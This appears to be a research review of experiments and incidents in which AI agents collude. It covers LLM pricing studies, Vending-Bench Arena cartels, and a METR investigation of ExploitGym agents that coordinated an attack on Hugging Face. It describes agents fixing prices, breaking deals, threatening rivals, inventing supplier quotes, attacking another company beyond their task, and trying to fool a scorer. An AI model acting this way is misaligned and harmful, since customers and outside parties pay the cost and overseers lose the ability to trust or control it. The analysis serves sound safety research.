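Fish and colleagues also estimated how each seller's price depended on both sellers' prices in the previous period. With the prompt that led to higher prices, a seller cut its price by about 0.01 after its rival cut by 0.10. If the rival kept its price down, the seller's cut would eventually grow to about 0.02. The researchers regard this pattern as consistent with reward and punishment.

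A reaction that small would not deter a seller that knew about it from cutting its price. Suppose both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.65. The other eventually drops to about 1.77, and the first seller's profit rises from 0.327 to 0.348 per period. But the estimate averages over ordinary price movements, and the agents might have reacted more strongly to a sudden deep cut. If not, their fear of a price war was mostly mistaken.

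### Dividing a market instead of raising prices

Sellers can also avoid competing by selling different things. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), two firms run by GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 agents repeatedly chose how much of two products to supply. Each firm could make one product more cheaply than its rival. According to Lee, each firm withdrew from the product its rival made more cheaply, although the agents exchanged no messages.

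A hypothetical example shows why this can be profitable. Suppose the price of a kettle is $100 minus $1 for each kettle supplied that week. Shop A can make a kettle for $40 and shop B for $55. Demand for toasters is the same, but a toaster costs A $55 to make and B $40.

| | Both shops sell both products | Each sells only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Kettles from shop A | 25 | 30 |
| Kettles from shop B | 10 | 0 |
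| Price of a kettle | $65 | $70 |
| Each shop's total profit | $725 | $900 |

The first column shows the competitive outcome, in which neither shop could gain by changing only its own quantities. When the shops divide the market, both earn more and customers pay $5 more per item. Each shop also has an incentive to break the arrangement. If shop A supplies 30 kettles, shop B could earn about $56 a week by returning to the kettle market with seven or eight.

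A firm can withdraw from a product without colluding. If shop B's cost were $70 or more, it would stop making kettles under ordinary competition too. Showing that specialisation is collusive therefore requires comparing the agents' quantities with those that competing firms would supply. *Institutional AI* (2026) calls what Lin's agents did "explicit market division", but the agents never stated an agreement to one another, so any collusion was tacit. Both models are now old.

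### Four models in eleven markets

Competing firms may well use models from different companies. Lee tested this case with four cheap models from 2025 and 2026: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash. Reasoning was off or at the lowest setting each company allowed, so the results may not apply to larger models or models that reason before answering.

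The agents competed in the four-seller market described earlier, with a Nash price of 1.33 and a monopoly price of 2.05. Their prompt was a shortened version of the Fish prompt that led to higher prices, and they saw the last 20 periods and two short notes to themselves. Lee tested eleven kinds of market: four in which all the sellers used the same model, six with two sellers on each of two models, and one with all four models. Lee ran each kind 20 times for 200 periods and calculated the scores from the last 50. A market counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of those 50 periods.

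| All four sellers use | Collusion index | Average price | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 of 20 |

GPT's average price was far above the monopoly price, although its negative index looks like a sign of fierce competition. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two others they fell below cost. The GPT agents' notes contained a rule to stay close to the other sellers' prices but no calculation of profit, so prices followed whichever seller had moved last.

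The other averages also combine runs with different outcomes. In half of the DeepSeek markets, sellers repeatedly undercut each other by one cent until prices were near the Nash price, while the other half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and four of the Gemini markets stayed there. On average, customers in the Gemini and GPT markets were worse off than they would have been under a cartel charging the monopoly price.

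Lee concludes that the tendency to collude is a property of the model. The differences between models are large enough to support this for the prompt and market tested, but Fish and colleagues found that changing a few lines of the prompt can also change prices considerably. With the same prompt, DeepSeek's index was 0.04 in the first ten runs and 0.43 in ten more the next day. That difference may be chance, but it means the 0.24 is a rough figure.

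### Whether mixing models lowers prices

If sellers keep prices high by predicting one another, this should be harder for different models than for copies of the same model. Lee tested this by comparing each mixed market with the average of the single-model markets for the same models.

| Models in the market | Collusion index | Average of their single-model markets | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
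| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 of 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 of 20 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 of 20 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 of 20 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 of 20 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 of 20 |
| All four | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 of 20 |

The mixed markets had an average index of 0.31 and the single-model markets 0.40, which is not a significant difference. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Lee summarises, used Lin's two-product market and also found about as much collusion between different companies' models as between copies of the same model.

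Lee argues that the effect depends on which models are in the market. Gemini sellers always opened at 3.00 and Claude sellers at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which both models almost stopped changing them. Markets with a Gemini seller therefore tended to start and settle at higher prices. In the early periods, Claude followed DeepSeek's prices down.

This explanation fits the pattern in the table, but the evidence for any one mixture is weak. If there were no real effects, seven independent tests would still have about a 30% chance of producing at least one significant result at the 5% level. After Lee corrected for the number of tests, none of the seven mixing effects was significant on the study's main test. The effect in the four-model market was significant on a second test (corrected p = 0.049). The uncorrected p-values that Lee reports imply that the effect in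 the Gemini and Claude market should have been significant on that test too.

The four-model market had the greatest variety, but it also contained a GPT seller, and either could explain its low index. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT settled, compared with 102 of the 120 without it. Lee didn't run a market with Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek but no GPT, which would have helped to separate the two causes.

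### The seller that keeps the price high earns least

In the markets with two models, the model that charged slightly less was usually more profitable. When Gemini and DeepSeek competed, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. At those prices, each Gemini seller gets 19.6% of customers and earns 0.167 per period, while each DeepSeek seller gets 25.0% and earns 0.197.

DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude earned more than Gemini, and all three earned more than GPT. Gemini did the most to keep prices high but earned the least of the three collusive models. In the four-model market, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek, and Gemini was still third.

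Economists call this pattern price leadership. One firm sets a high price, and the others charge slightly less and take some of its customers. Fish and colleagues had seen something similar when they gave each of two GPT-4 sellers a different prompt. Both sellers charged more than the Nash price, and the one with the prompt that tends to produce higher prices charged more than the other but earned less.

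The leader may still do better than it would in a price war. Gemini sellers had an index of 0.59 alongside DeepSeek, whereas sellers in all-DeepSeek markets averaged 0.24. The DeepSeek followers had an index of 0.87, which is also higher than the 0.72 of an all-Gemini market. A shop whose rivals use Gemini might therefore want DeepSeek, but if every shop chose it, they would all earn the lower profits of an all-DeepSeek market. This is only a plausible inference, because Lee didn't test what happens when a single seller switches.

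### Differences in patience and information

Keppo and colleagues studied other differences between sellers and concluded that collusion among LLM agents is fragile. In their mathematical model, two sellers follow a grim trigger strategy, which fails if either is too impatient or too unlikely to notice the other undercutting.

They tested these predictions with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the same two-seller market that Fish used. The prompt gave patient agents a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient ones a discount factor of 0, so that only the current period counted. Each pairing had ten runs of up to 1,000 periods. A run ended early if the sellers' prices stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods in a row.

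| The two sellers | Average price | Above the Nash price of 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 22% |
| Both impatient | 1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
| One sees the other's past prices, one does not | 1.58 | 7% |
| One with 32 billion parameters, one with 14 billion | 1.78 | 21% |
| One LLM, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 1.51 | 2% |
| One LLM, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 1.58 | 8% |

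Differences in patience and information lowered prices, as the mathematical model predicts. But the model also predicts that prices will fall to the Nash price when one seller in a pair is completely impatient, and these agents' prices stayed 10% above it. Something besides a grim trigger must therefore be keeping their prices above the Nash price.

Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later, and prices didn't change. This result is compatible with patience affecting prices, because a seller can prefer early profit and still care about the future. In this market, a discount factor of about 0.40 is enough for a grim trigger strategy to support the monopoly price, so a mild preference for early profit shouldn't change prices.

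The difference in size between the two LLMs had almost no effect on the price, although the sellers took more than twice as long to settle. This agrees with Lee's finding that using different models is not a reliable protection. In one run, the larger model kept its price steady early on and the smaller one began to follow it. The larger model then charged slightly less and took more of the customers.

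Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learning programs to the programs' inability to interpret the LLM's attempts to signal cooperation through prices. A simpler possible explanation is that the programs had trained with a partner of their own kind. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that such programs lose most of their high prices when paired with any new partner, even another Q-learning program. Training a Q-learning program with the LLM from the start would be a fairer test.

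### How fragile the high prices are

Keppo and colleagues also tested groups of three, four and five patient sellers. They report that larger groups break up collusion, but they measured every price increase against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers, even though the Nash price is lower with more sellers, as the table shows.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47, as reported | Nash price for that many sellers | Above that Nash price |
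|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

The three sellers charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three. Four sellers priced as far above their competitive level as two sellers did above theirs. The figure for five is the lowest seller's price at the end of the run, because prices in those markets never settled. Adding sellers seems to make high prices harder to reach and less stable, but the reported figures understate how much the customers of four or five sellers were still overpaying.

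In a smaller check with GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pairing, two patient sellers charged an average of 2.31, well above the monopoly price of 1.92. The average fell to 2.00 when one seller was impatient, and to 2.09 when one couldn't see the other's past prices. Keppo and colleagues count these falls as weaker collusion, but measured by profit, the sellers colluded more successfully. Their profit index is only about 0.14 if both charge 2.31, compared with about 0.96 if both charge 2.00.

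Customers gain from the lower price either way, but they would still pay more than a monopolist would charge. Differences in patience or information therefore do not guarantee competitive prices, and how much they help depends on the model.

### What each seller can see

The same model can also behave differently depending on how a firm connects it to the market. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two set-ups. In one, the LLM set a price every period after reading the full list of recent prices, including the rival's. The other called the LLM only once every 25 or 50 periods, which is cheaper. The LLM received a summary of its own results, without the rival's prices, and gave a probability for each possible price. A program then drew prices at random using those probabilities.

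They tested both set-ups in a market where the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every customer, or shares them if there is a tie. Since a seller can take the whole market by charging slightly less than its rivals, the competitive price is close to cost. Most of the older learning programs that Bichler and colleagues tried ended up charging close to that price.

Even in this setting, two LLM sellers that read the full price history kept their prices high, and customers received 15% of the gains from trade. With the cheaper set-up, prices fell close to cost and customers received 95%.

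The researchers changed one feature at a time in Fish's two-seller market to find out which difference mattered. Prices stayed at the monopoly level when the LLM gave probabilities instead of a single price, or when it received a shorter price history. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the history with a summary each removed about half of the increase over the Nash price, and doing both lowered prices further. With every feature of the lower-priced set-up in place, 13% of the increase remained. Each version was run five times and results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

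The result supports Keppo's finding about information, but hiding rivals' prices doesn't always prevent high prices. In one run in the harsh market, an LLM that read the full history competed against one that couldn't see its rival's prices. The LLM with the full history repeatedly returned to a high price. The other LLM's own sales showed that high prices were profitable, so it raised its price too, but usually stayed below its rival. This second LLM earned 71% of the profit over the last 100 periods.

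When both could see each other's prices, the first seller charged the highest permitted price, 0.36, in each of the last 100 periods. The second matched that price in two thirds of them and undercut it by one step in the rest, taking all the customers each time. The second seller earned 66% of the profit, and the first never responded. Bichler and colleagues call this anchor-and-harvest, and it resembles the price leadership in Lee's markets. They ran each of these combinations only once, so we can't tell from the runs how often this happens.

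Firms may have a reason to use LLM sellers even where the LLMs don't raise prices. Against four older learning programs, the cheaper set-up earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit over 2,000 periods, mainly by undercutting programs that were still experimenting. Some programs that made full use of the rival's prices did better, and one earned 71% of the profit against an LLM that read the full history.

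### Whether this is collusion

Much of this is collusion under the broad definition, which requires only prices above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues use a version in which learning algorithms produce such prices without anyone designing them to. Lee's Claude and Gemini markets qualify, as do about half of the DeepSeek markets and all the pairs of patient sellers that Keppo and colleagues tested. The GPT markets that drifted to about 3.00 also qualify, though their sellers would have earned more by competing. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but their sellers that read the full history also kept prices above the competitive level.

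None of this pricing is collusion if the definition requires an agreement, because the agents could communicate only through their prices and no seller promised anything to another. In Lee's markets, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek used forms of the word "collusion" in 21% to 34% of their notes, but the other sellers could not read those notes.

The economists' definition of collusion is the hardest to apply because it depends on why sellers don't undercut each other. The best evidence that sellers expect punishment for undercutting is Fish's experiment with GPT-4's notes, in which a plan to avoid a price war made the agent charge more. This expectation can keep prices high even if it is wrong, as long as no seller tests it by undercutting.

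There is less evidence that the sellers would punish a rival. Lee counted how often a seller lowered its price in the period after a rival newly undercut it by at least a cent.

| Seller | Periods 2 to 30 | Periods 31 to 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 54% | 18% |
| Gemini | 51% | 22% |
| GPT | 23% | 30% |
| DeepSeek | 63% | 31% |

After the early periods, no model responded to most undercuts. Lee also reports that sellers were within two cents of the undercutting rival in the next period 48% to 68% of the time. This measure can include sellers that did not retaliate, because a seller undercut by one cent is already that close without changing its price. Effective punishment would have made undercutting unprofitable, but DeepSeek kept its advantage to the end in the Gemini and DeepSeek markets.

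Inertia explains much of this without any threat. Claude and Gemini changed their prices in only 3% and 8% of the later periods, so their markets stayed wherever the early price cuts had stopped. The clearest case is the Gemini markets that remained at 3.00, where every seller could have earned more by charging less. By the economists' definition, this is a failure to explore rather than collusion.

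The low response rates don't rule out punishment. Sellers may mostly make small undercuts that aren't worth answering, and never make the large ones that would provoke a price war because they expect retaliation. Forcing one seller to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning programs, would test this. If the other LLM sellers left their prices alone after a deep cut, the high prices would depend on inertia or on a mistaken expectation of retaliation.

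## Pricing agents that can make agreements

Sellers that see only one another's prices must guess how a rival would react to a price cut. If they can also exchange messages, one can suggest a price and the others can promise to charge it, which makes any collusion explicit. Messages also make collusion easier to recognise, because a high price that follows a written promise is unlikely to be an accident.

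Much of the recent evidence comes from a game in which different companies' models run rival vending machines for a simulated year.

### How the vending game works

The game began as a single-agent test, described in *Vending-Bench 2* by Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents.

1. The agent starts with $500 and a vending machine, and pays $2 a day for the machine's location.
2. It searches for wholesalers and negotiates with them by email. Some overcharge or try to trick it.
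3. It stocks the machine and sets the prices. Sales depend on price, season, weather and the day of the week, and unhappy customers may write to demand a refund.
4. After a year, its score is the money in its bank account. The game ends early if it fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row.

A single run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to the prompt, the agent will be "judged solely on [its] bank account balance" at the end of the year.

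In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade goods and send money, but each agent's score depends only on its own balance. Inc. Russia reports that in a July 2026 round, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models they were, because they all used human pseudonyms. They could complain to a simulated management, but it never intervened.

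Customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, so an agent can take most of a rival's sales by charging slightly less. This should make competition fierce, and sellers therefore have a lot to gain from agreeing to stop undercutting each other.

### The cartels of 2026

Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three of its rivals into a cartel that fixed prices at $2.50 and $3.00. The rivals ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. Inc. quotes an email in which Opus 4.6 told one rival that it was already coordinating with another. Knowing this may have made the rival more willing to join, since a seller that raises its price alone loses its customers.

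Two later Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, also formed cartels. Opus 4.8 did so less often, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In one run, it noted the game's tool for reporting unfair behaviour but reasoned that no rule prohibited coordinating prices. It then agreed to a rival's proposal and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. The testers found none of the deception they had seen in the earlier models.

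Claude Fable 5, released in June, was more prone to collude. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs in which it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 proposed every cartel, and Opus 4.8 accepted proposals but GPT-5.5 never did.

In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive. Part of the reason may be that Fable 5 sent its rivals about six times as many emails as Opus 4.8 did. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice as high.

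Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games. In the July round, it faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. It agreed on minimum prices and also tried to divide the market by product type so that the sellers wouldn't compete on the same items. Lin's agents had ended up with a similar division without exchanging messages.

Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 also broke 11 agreements in total, compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi. Judging which agent was least reliable would require knowing how many agreements each one made, because an agent that makes more has more to break. If Opus had made 40 agreements and Sol only three, for example, Sol would have broken a larger share.

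### Why agents agree and then cheat

One of the July agreements lasted less than a day. Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15 a bottle, when a bottle cost $1.50 wholesale. Once the others had agreed, Sol charged $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day Opus cut its price to $2.14 too. Sol then complained to the management and demanded that they intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it.

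A simplified example shows why both the agreement and the cheating were tempting. Suppose 30 customers a day each buy a bottle from the cheapest of three machines, splitting evenly between machines that tie for the lowest price. Before the agreement, all three sellers charge $1.60.

| Prices | Daily profit of the seller that cuts first | Daily profit of each other seller |
|---|---|---|
| All charge $1.60 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
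| All keep to $2.15 | $6.50 | $6.50 |
| One charges $2.14, the others $2.15 | $19.20 | $0 |
| All charge $2.14 | $6.40 | $6.40 |

The agreement makes undercutting much more valuable. When everyone charges $1.60, a seller that cuts its price by a cent earns $2.70 that day, an extra $1.70. Under the agreement, the same cut earns an extra $12.70.

An agent that can persuade its rivals to raise their prices can therefore gain twice. Its profit first rises from $1.00 to $6.50 at the customers' expense. It then gains another $12.70 by breaking its promise, and almost all of that money comes from the rivals that believed it.

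Whether cheating pays in the long run depends on how the others respond. If they only match the new price, as Opus did, each seller earns 10 cents a day less than it would have under the agreement, so the cheat would take 127 days to lose what it gained in one. If the others return to $1.60 permanently, the cheat loses $5.50 a day and has lost its entire gain by the third day. Matching a rival's price is therefore a weak punishment for a small cut, even though it stops the rival from taking more customers.

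The agreement can also harm customers after it breaks down. At $2.14, they still pay 54 cents more than they did before the agreement. Repeated undercutting could bring the price back down, but a broken agreement may not mean that competition has returned.

The game's fixed length gives agents another reason to cheat. As in any market with a known last period, agents that plan ahead should trust promises less throughout the year, although some agents in the Arena evidently don't.

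### How agents try to enforce a promise

No court would enforce a price-fixing agreement, and the Arena's management ignored complaints, so agents that wanted their rivals to keep a promise had to find another way to penalize them for breaking it.

Opus 4.8 often threatened price wars. It told one rival that Opus and an ally had "far deeper reserves" and would outlast the rival, then asked the rival to restore its earlier prices. A price war also costs the agent that starts it, so the threat is more credible from an agent with more money. An agent that is already ahead can therefore enforce an agreement more effectively.

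Opus 5 tried to control its rivals' supplies. It began selling goods wholesale and offered the other sellers discounts only if they charged the retail prices it specified. If they refused, it threatened a price war. Fable 5 planned something similar when it identified a chance to make a competitor depend on it for stock.

Controlling supplies can work better than threatening a price war, because a wholesaler can withdraw a discount from only the seller that cheats, without lowering its own retail prices. It also lets a skilled agent gain a position of power. These agents tried to do so through trade, unlike the kings in Borah's game, who were given their power by the rules.

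Agents may also try to hide breaches of an agreement from one another. Opus 5 planned to honour an agreement in general but cut the prices of its most profitable products. A rival that checked only a few prices might think Opus was complying. Vending machines display their prices, so such cheating is fairly easy to catch. Where sellers negotiate prices with each customer separately, secret discounts would be much harder to detect, and sellers would have less reason to trust one another's promises.

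Cartel members may also need to hide the cartel itself. Fable 5 reasoned that a pricing agreement could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". But members of a secret cartel can't ask an authority to punish a cheat without exposing themselves. Sol still asked for punishment when it complained about Opus. A human seller who sent that complaint to a competition authority might be giving evidence against their own cartel.

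### Whether colluding pays

The agents that made and broke the most agreements in the Arena had mixed results, which suggests that this was not the best way to earn money.

| Round | Agreements | Final standing |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 joined, GPT-5.5 refused | Fable 5 finished last |
| July 2026 | Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 made and broke agreements | Sol about $7,400, Opus 5 about $7,000, Kimi K3 about $3,200 |
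| September 2026 | None | GPT-6 Sol $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094, Grok 4.7 $7,930 |

The July balances come from TechFeed. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 in the single-agent game, where it had no rivals to collude with. Some news reports gave the impression that it won by colluding. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), for example, gives the $11,182 as the highest average balance.

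A seller can profit from a cartel without joining it. If two of the sellers in the example agree to charge $2.15, a third outside the agreement can charge $2.14 and earn $19.20 a day for as long as the other two hold their prices. GPT-5.5 refused every proposal and still finished ahead of Fable 5, which is consistent with profiting this way, though GPT-5.5 may have run its business better.

Ordinary business skill can outweigh any gain from an agreement. Opus 4.7 talked its suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. Opus 4.8 also often left its machine nearly empty and sent large sums to fraudulent wholesalers. The three agents in the September round had no cartel, yet they ended with more money between them than the three in July. The two rounds used different models, so they don't show that the July agents would have earned more by competing.

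The Arena also does not show how much the emails raised prices. Agents can always write to one another there, so there is no otherwise identical market without messages to compare with. Fish and colleagues found that sellers can keep prices high without communicating, so some of the increase might have happened without any promises. Running the same models without email would show how much the emails added.

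### Newer models that refused

In the most recent round, however, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no collusion by any of the three models in four Arena games. Opus 5.5 considered colluding about thirty times and rejected it each time, whereas Opus 5 had joined cartels in every game two months earlier.

Opus 5.5 often considered colluding, so its clean record can't be explained by the idea never occurring to it. But the three models played only against one another. Opus 4.8 proposed no cartels in its games with Fable 5, yet it joined them when asked. A model may look well behaved until a rival repeatedly invites it to collude, so playing Opus 5.5 against Fable 5 or Opus 5 would be a harder test.

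Refusing to fix prices also didn't stop the agents from lying. In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused its request for a lower price. Opus 5.5 then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol also lied to suppliers, which the testers had not seen a GPT model do before, and Grok 4.7 lied to both suppliers and rivals.

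In these judgements, Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the agent had the true figure in the text available to it at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the number. This avoids treating a forgotten price as deception, but it may miss lies for which there is no such evidence.

### Did the instructions cause the collusion?

The agents' instructions make the bank balance the only measure of success and do not tell the agents to obey competition law. One could argue that an agent that fixes prices under such instructions is only pursuing the goal it was given.

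The instructions surely contribute, but they can't be the whole cause, because GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 also played for money and refused to collude. The differences between models suggest that training affects which methods an agent treats as acceptable when its instructions state only the goal.

A real owner might well give an agent similar instructions to maximise profit and assume that it would stay within the law. It is hard to tell whether the Arena's agents ignored a rule they knew or had concluded that no rule applied. In at least one run, Fable 5 did know the rule. It called price fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then proposed it later in the same run.

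It would be useful to rerun the experiment with one sentence added to the agents' instructions forbidding price agreements, changing nothing else. If the cartels disappeared, a careful owner could prevent most of them, but if they continued in secret, the problem would be much more serious.

### Did the agents know it was a game?

The models often realise that they are in a simulation, so they may treat price fixing as a move in a game that harms nobody, much as people lie in poker without becoming less honest at work. Fable 5 reasoned similarly that it could skip a refund because the customers were "part of the simulation anyway".

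But awareness can also make an agent behave better than it otherwise would. Opus 4.8 sometimes turned down a cartel on the grounds that the simulation might punish collusion, and its refusals of unethical actions seemed to be based more often on possible consequences than on ethics. An agent like this might collude more in a real market if it concluded that nobody was watching. The Arena's collusion rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the rate in deployment.

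Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the artificial setting is no reason to dismiss the results. According to Inc. Russia, he believes that people can usually tell a game from real life but that nobody has shown that current models can. An agent that reads only emails and price lists receives much the same text whether or not the customers exist. If it mistakes a real market for a simulation, its excuse that nobody gets hurt will be false.

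This is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it doesn't show how often the mistake would happen. Comparing games in which an agent mentions the simulation with games in which it doesn't could help. However, an agent may be aware of the simulation without writing it down, and an agent looking for an excuse to collude may be more likely to mention it.

Awareness alone also does not easily explain what the agents refused to do. Fable 5 lied and colluded but would not commit insurance fraud, even when the testers tried to make it do so. The insurer and the customers were both fictional, so neither could lose real money. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the misconduct that is easiest to detect. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than price fixing. The simulations don't distinguish between these explanations.

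### Few games, chosen examples

Each round of the Arena has only a handful of games. A year-long game contains thousands of decisions, but they are not independent, because one early email can lead to a cartel that lasts for months. Six games with a cartel in each are good evidence that Opus 5 colludes readily in this setting, but six games are too few to estimate precisely how often it does. An agent that colluded in 65% of games would still have about an 8% chance of colluding in all six.

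The researchers accept that Vending-Bench provides individual observations more than a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness. The quotations from agents' private reasoning show that a model can decide to form a cartel. Because the testers chose those quotations, the counts across games are a better guide to how often this happens.

### Anthropic's own audits

Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5 was much more favourable. In July 2026, the company said the model had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models, according to TechFeed. Within days, reports appeared that the model had broken agreements and invented supplier quotes.

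The two findings can both be true, because a model can have a low overall rate of deception and still deceive often in one unusual setting, such as a year of competition for money. A firm that wants to use the model for pricing therefore needs to know its results in markets specifically.

Tests of deception may also miss collusion. Three sellers can fix a price without lying to anyone or breaking a promise to one another. Their agents may even be serving their principals faithfully, since the owners of the machines earn more. Customers lose by paying more, and an audit that looks mainly at how a model treats its own user may not measure that harm.

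## Coordinated harm outside markets

Agents can also cooperate to harm outsiders when nothing is for sale. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let a researcher from Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examine the agents' messages and private reasoning. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

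### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can break into software, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target program by using one particular weakness. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into this way, which left many agents with an impossible task.

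Some agents looked for a way to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another. On the evening of 8 July, one agent started a message board by asking for help. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

About 95% of the attackers were copies of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says the research model was the main driver of the incident and that the models were running with reduced safeguards. METR thinks the filters OpenAI had switched off for the test would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

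The 700 attackers were 58% of the agents on the board, but that figure understates how willing the agents were to join. Of the 533 already established when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though some may have done so only briefly. However, these agents had already chosen to use a board devoted largely to cheating, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the tens of thousands of agents that never used it would act.

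The attack faded on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

### How the agents divided the work

One agent organised much of the early work. The agent that started the board had the same task and passed its notes to the organiser, which had far more of its budget left. On 9 July, the organiser sent about 20% of all assignments on the board. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received an assignment that traced back to the organiser.

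The organiser had good information early and enough budget to keep working, and other agents accepted its assignments and often delegated parts of them. Its influence can't have come from greater ability, since nearly all the agents were copies of one model, and the rules of the test gave it no authority.

Its influence had faded by 11 July, when it was sending only about 5% of the assignments and others were leading the attack. An agent that had made one of the main breakthroughs became a coordinator, and the participants specialised in different parts of the work.

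The agents also developed rules for shared work. An agent could claim ownership of a project, ask the others to hold off, or veto a proposal. These rules did not work consistently. In one case, an agent invited objections to a risky plan, waited about 40 seconds and went ahead.

Some of the research required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn something. The organiser appointed recruiters to find agents near the end of their budgets and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer tried to delay, and another agent pressed it to keep its promise because the result could save hundreds of others. The volunteer wrote that its gut feeling was not to throw away its remaining budget, then decided to honour the commitment. METR did not confirm whether it went through with the experiment.

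### Objections and refusals

Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. METR describes only one that refused to take part at all, after concluding that the activity was malicious. Another decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen access. A third noted that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

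The agents sometimes enforced limits on one another. While hundreds of agents in the group were breaking into a company's servers, one proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and invited objections. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to gain access), and the first agent complied.

Claude Fable 5 also proposed cartels but refused to commit insurance fraud. A model's refusal to do one kind of harm is therefore poor evidence that it will refuse to do another.

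No agent in the July incident alerted a human, so the one refusal did not protect Hugging Face. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting one. Some thought that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to do it but did not look for one. Some treated the message board as the proper authority and reported their concerns there.

### What the agents wanted

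METR infers that the agents attacked mainly to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. Within hours of the board's creation, they had found a way to produce the hidden data for any task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject an answer they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped Hugging Face held information about the scorer that would help them fool it.

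The agents attacked another company to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't have. By METR's account, they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to identify the reasons that 100 agents gave when they joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
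| To find solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent assigned the work | 25 |
| To reset the target program | 25 |
| To help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour | 21 |

About 60 of these agents were motivated mainly by the scorer, and about 30 by solutions or other agents' records. These counts are uncertain because METR had no time to check them closely and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model gave a misleading account.

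### Collusion, imitation or many copies with one goal

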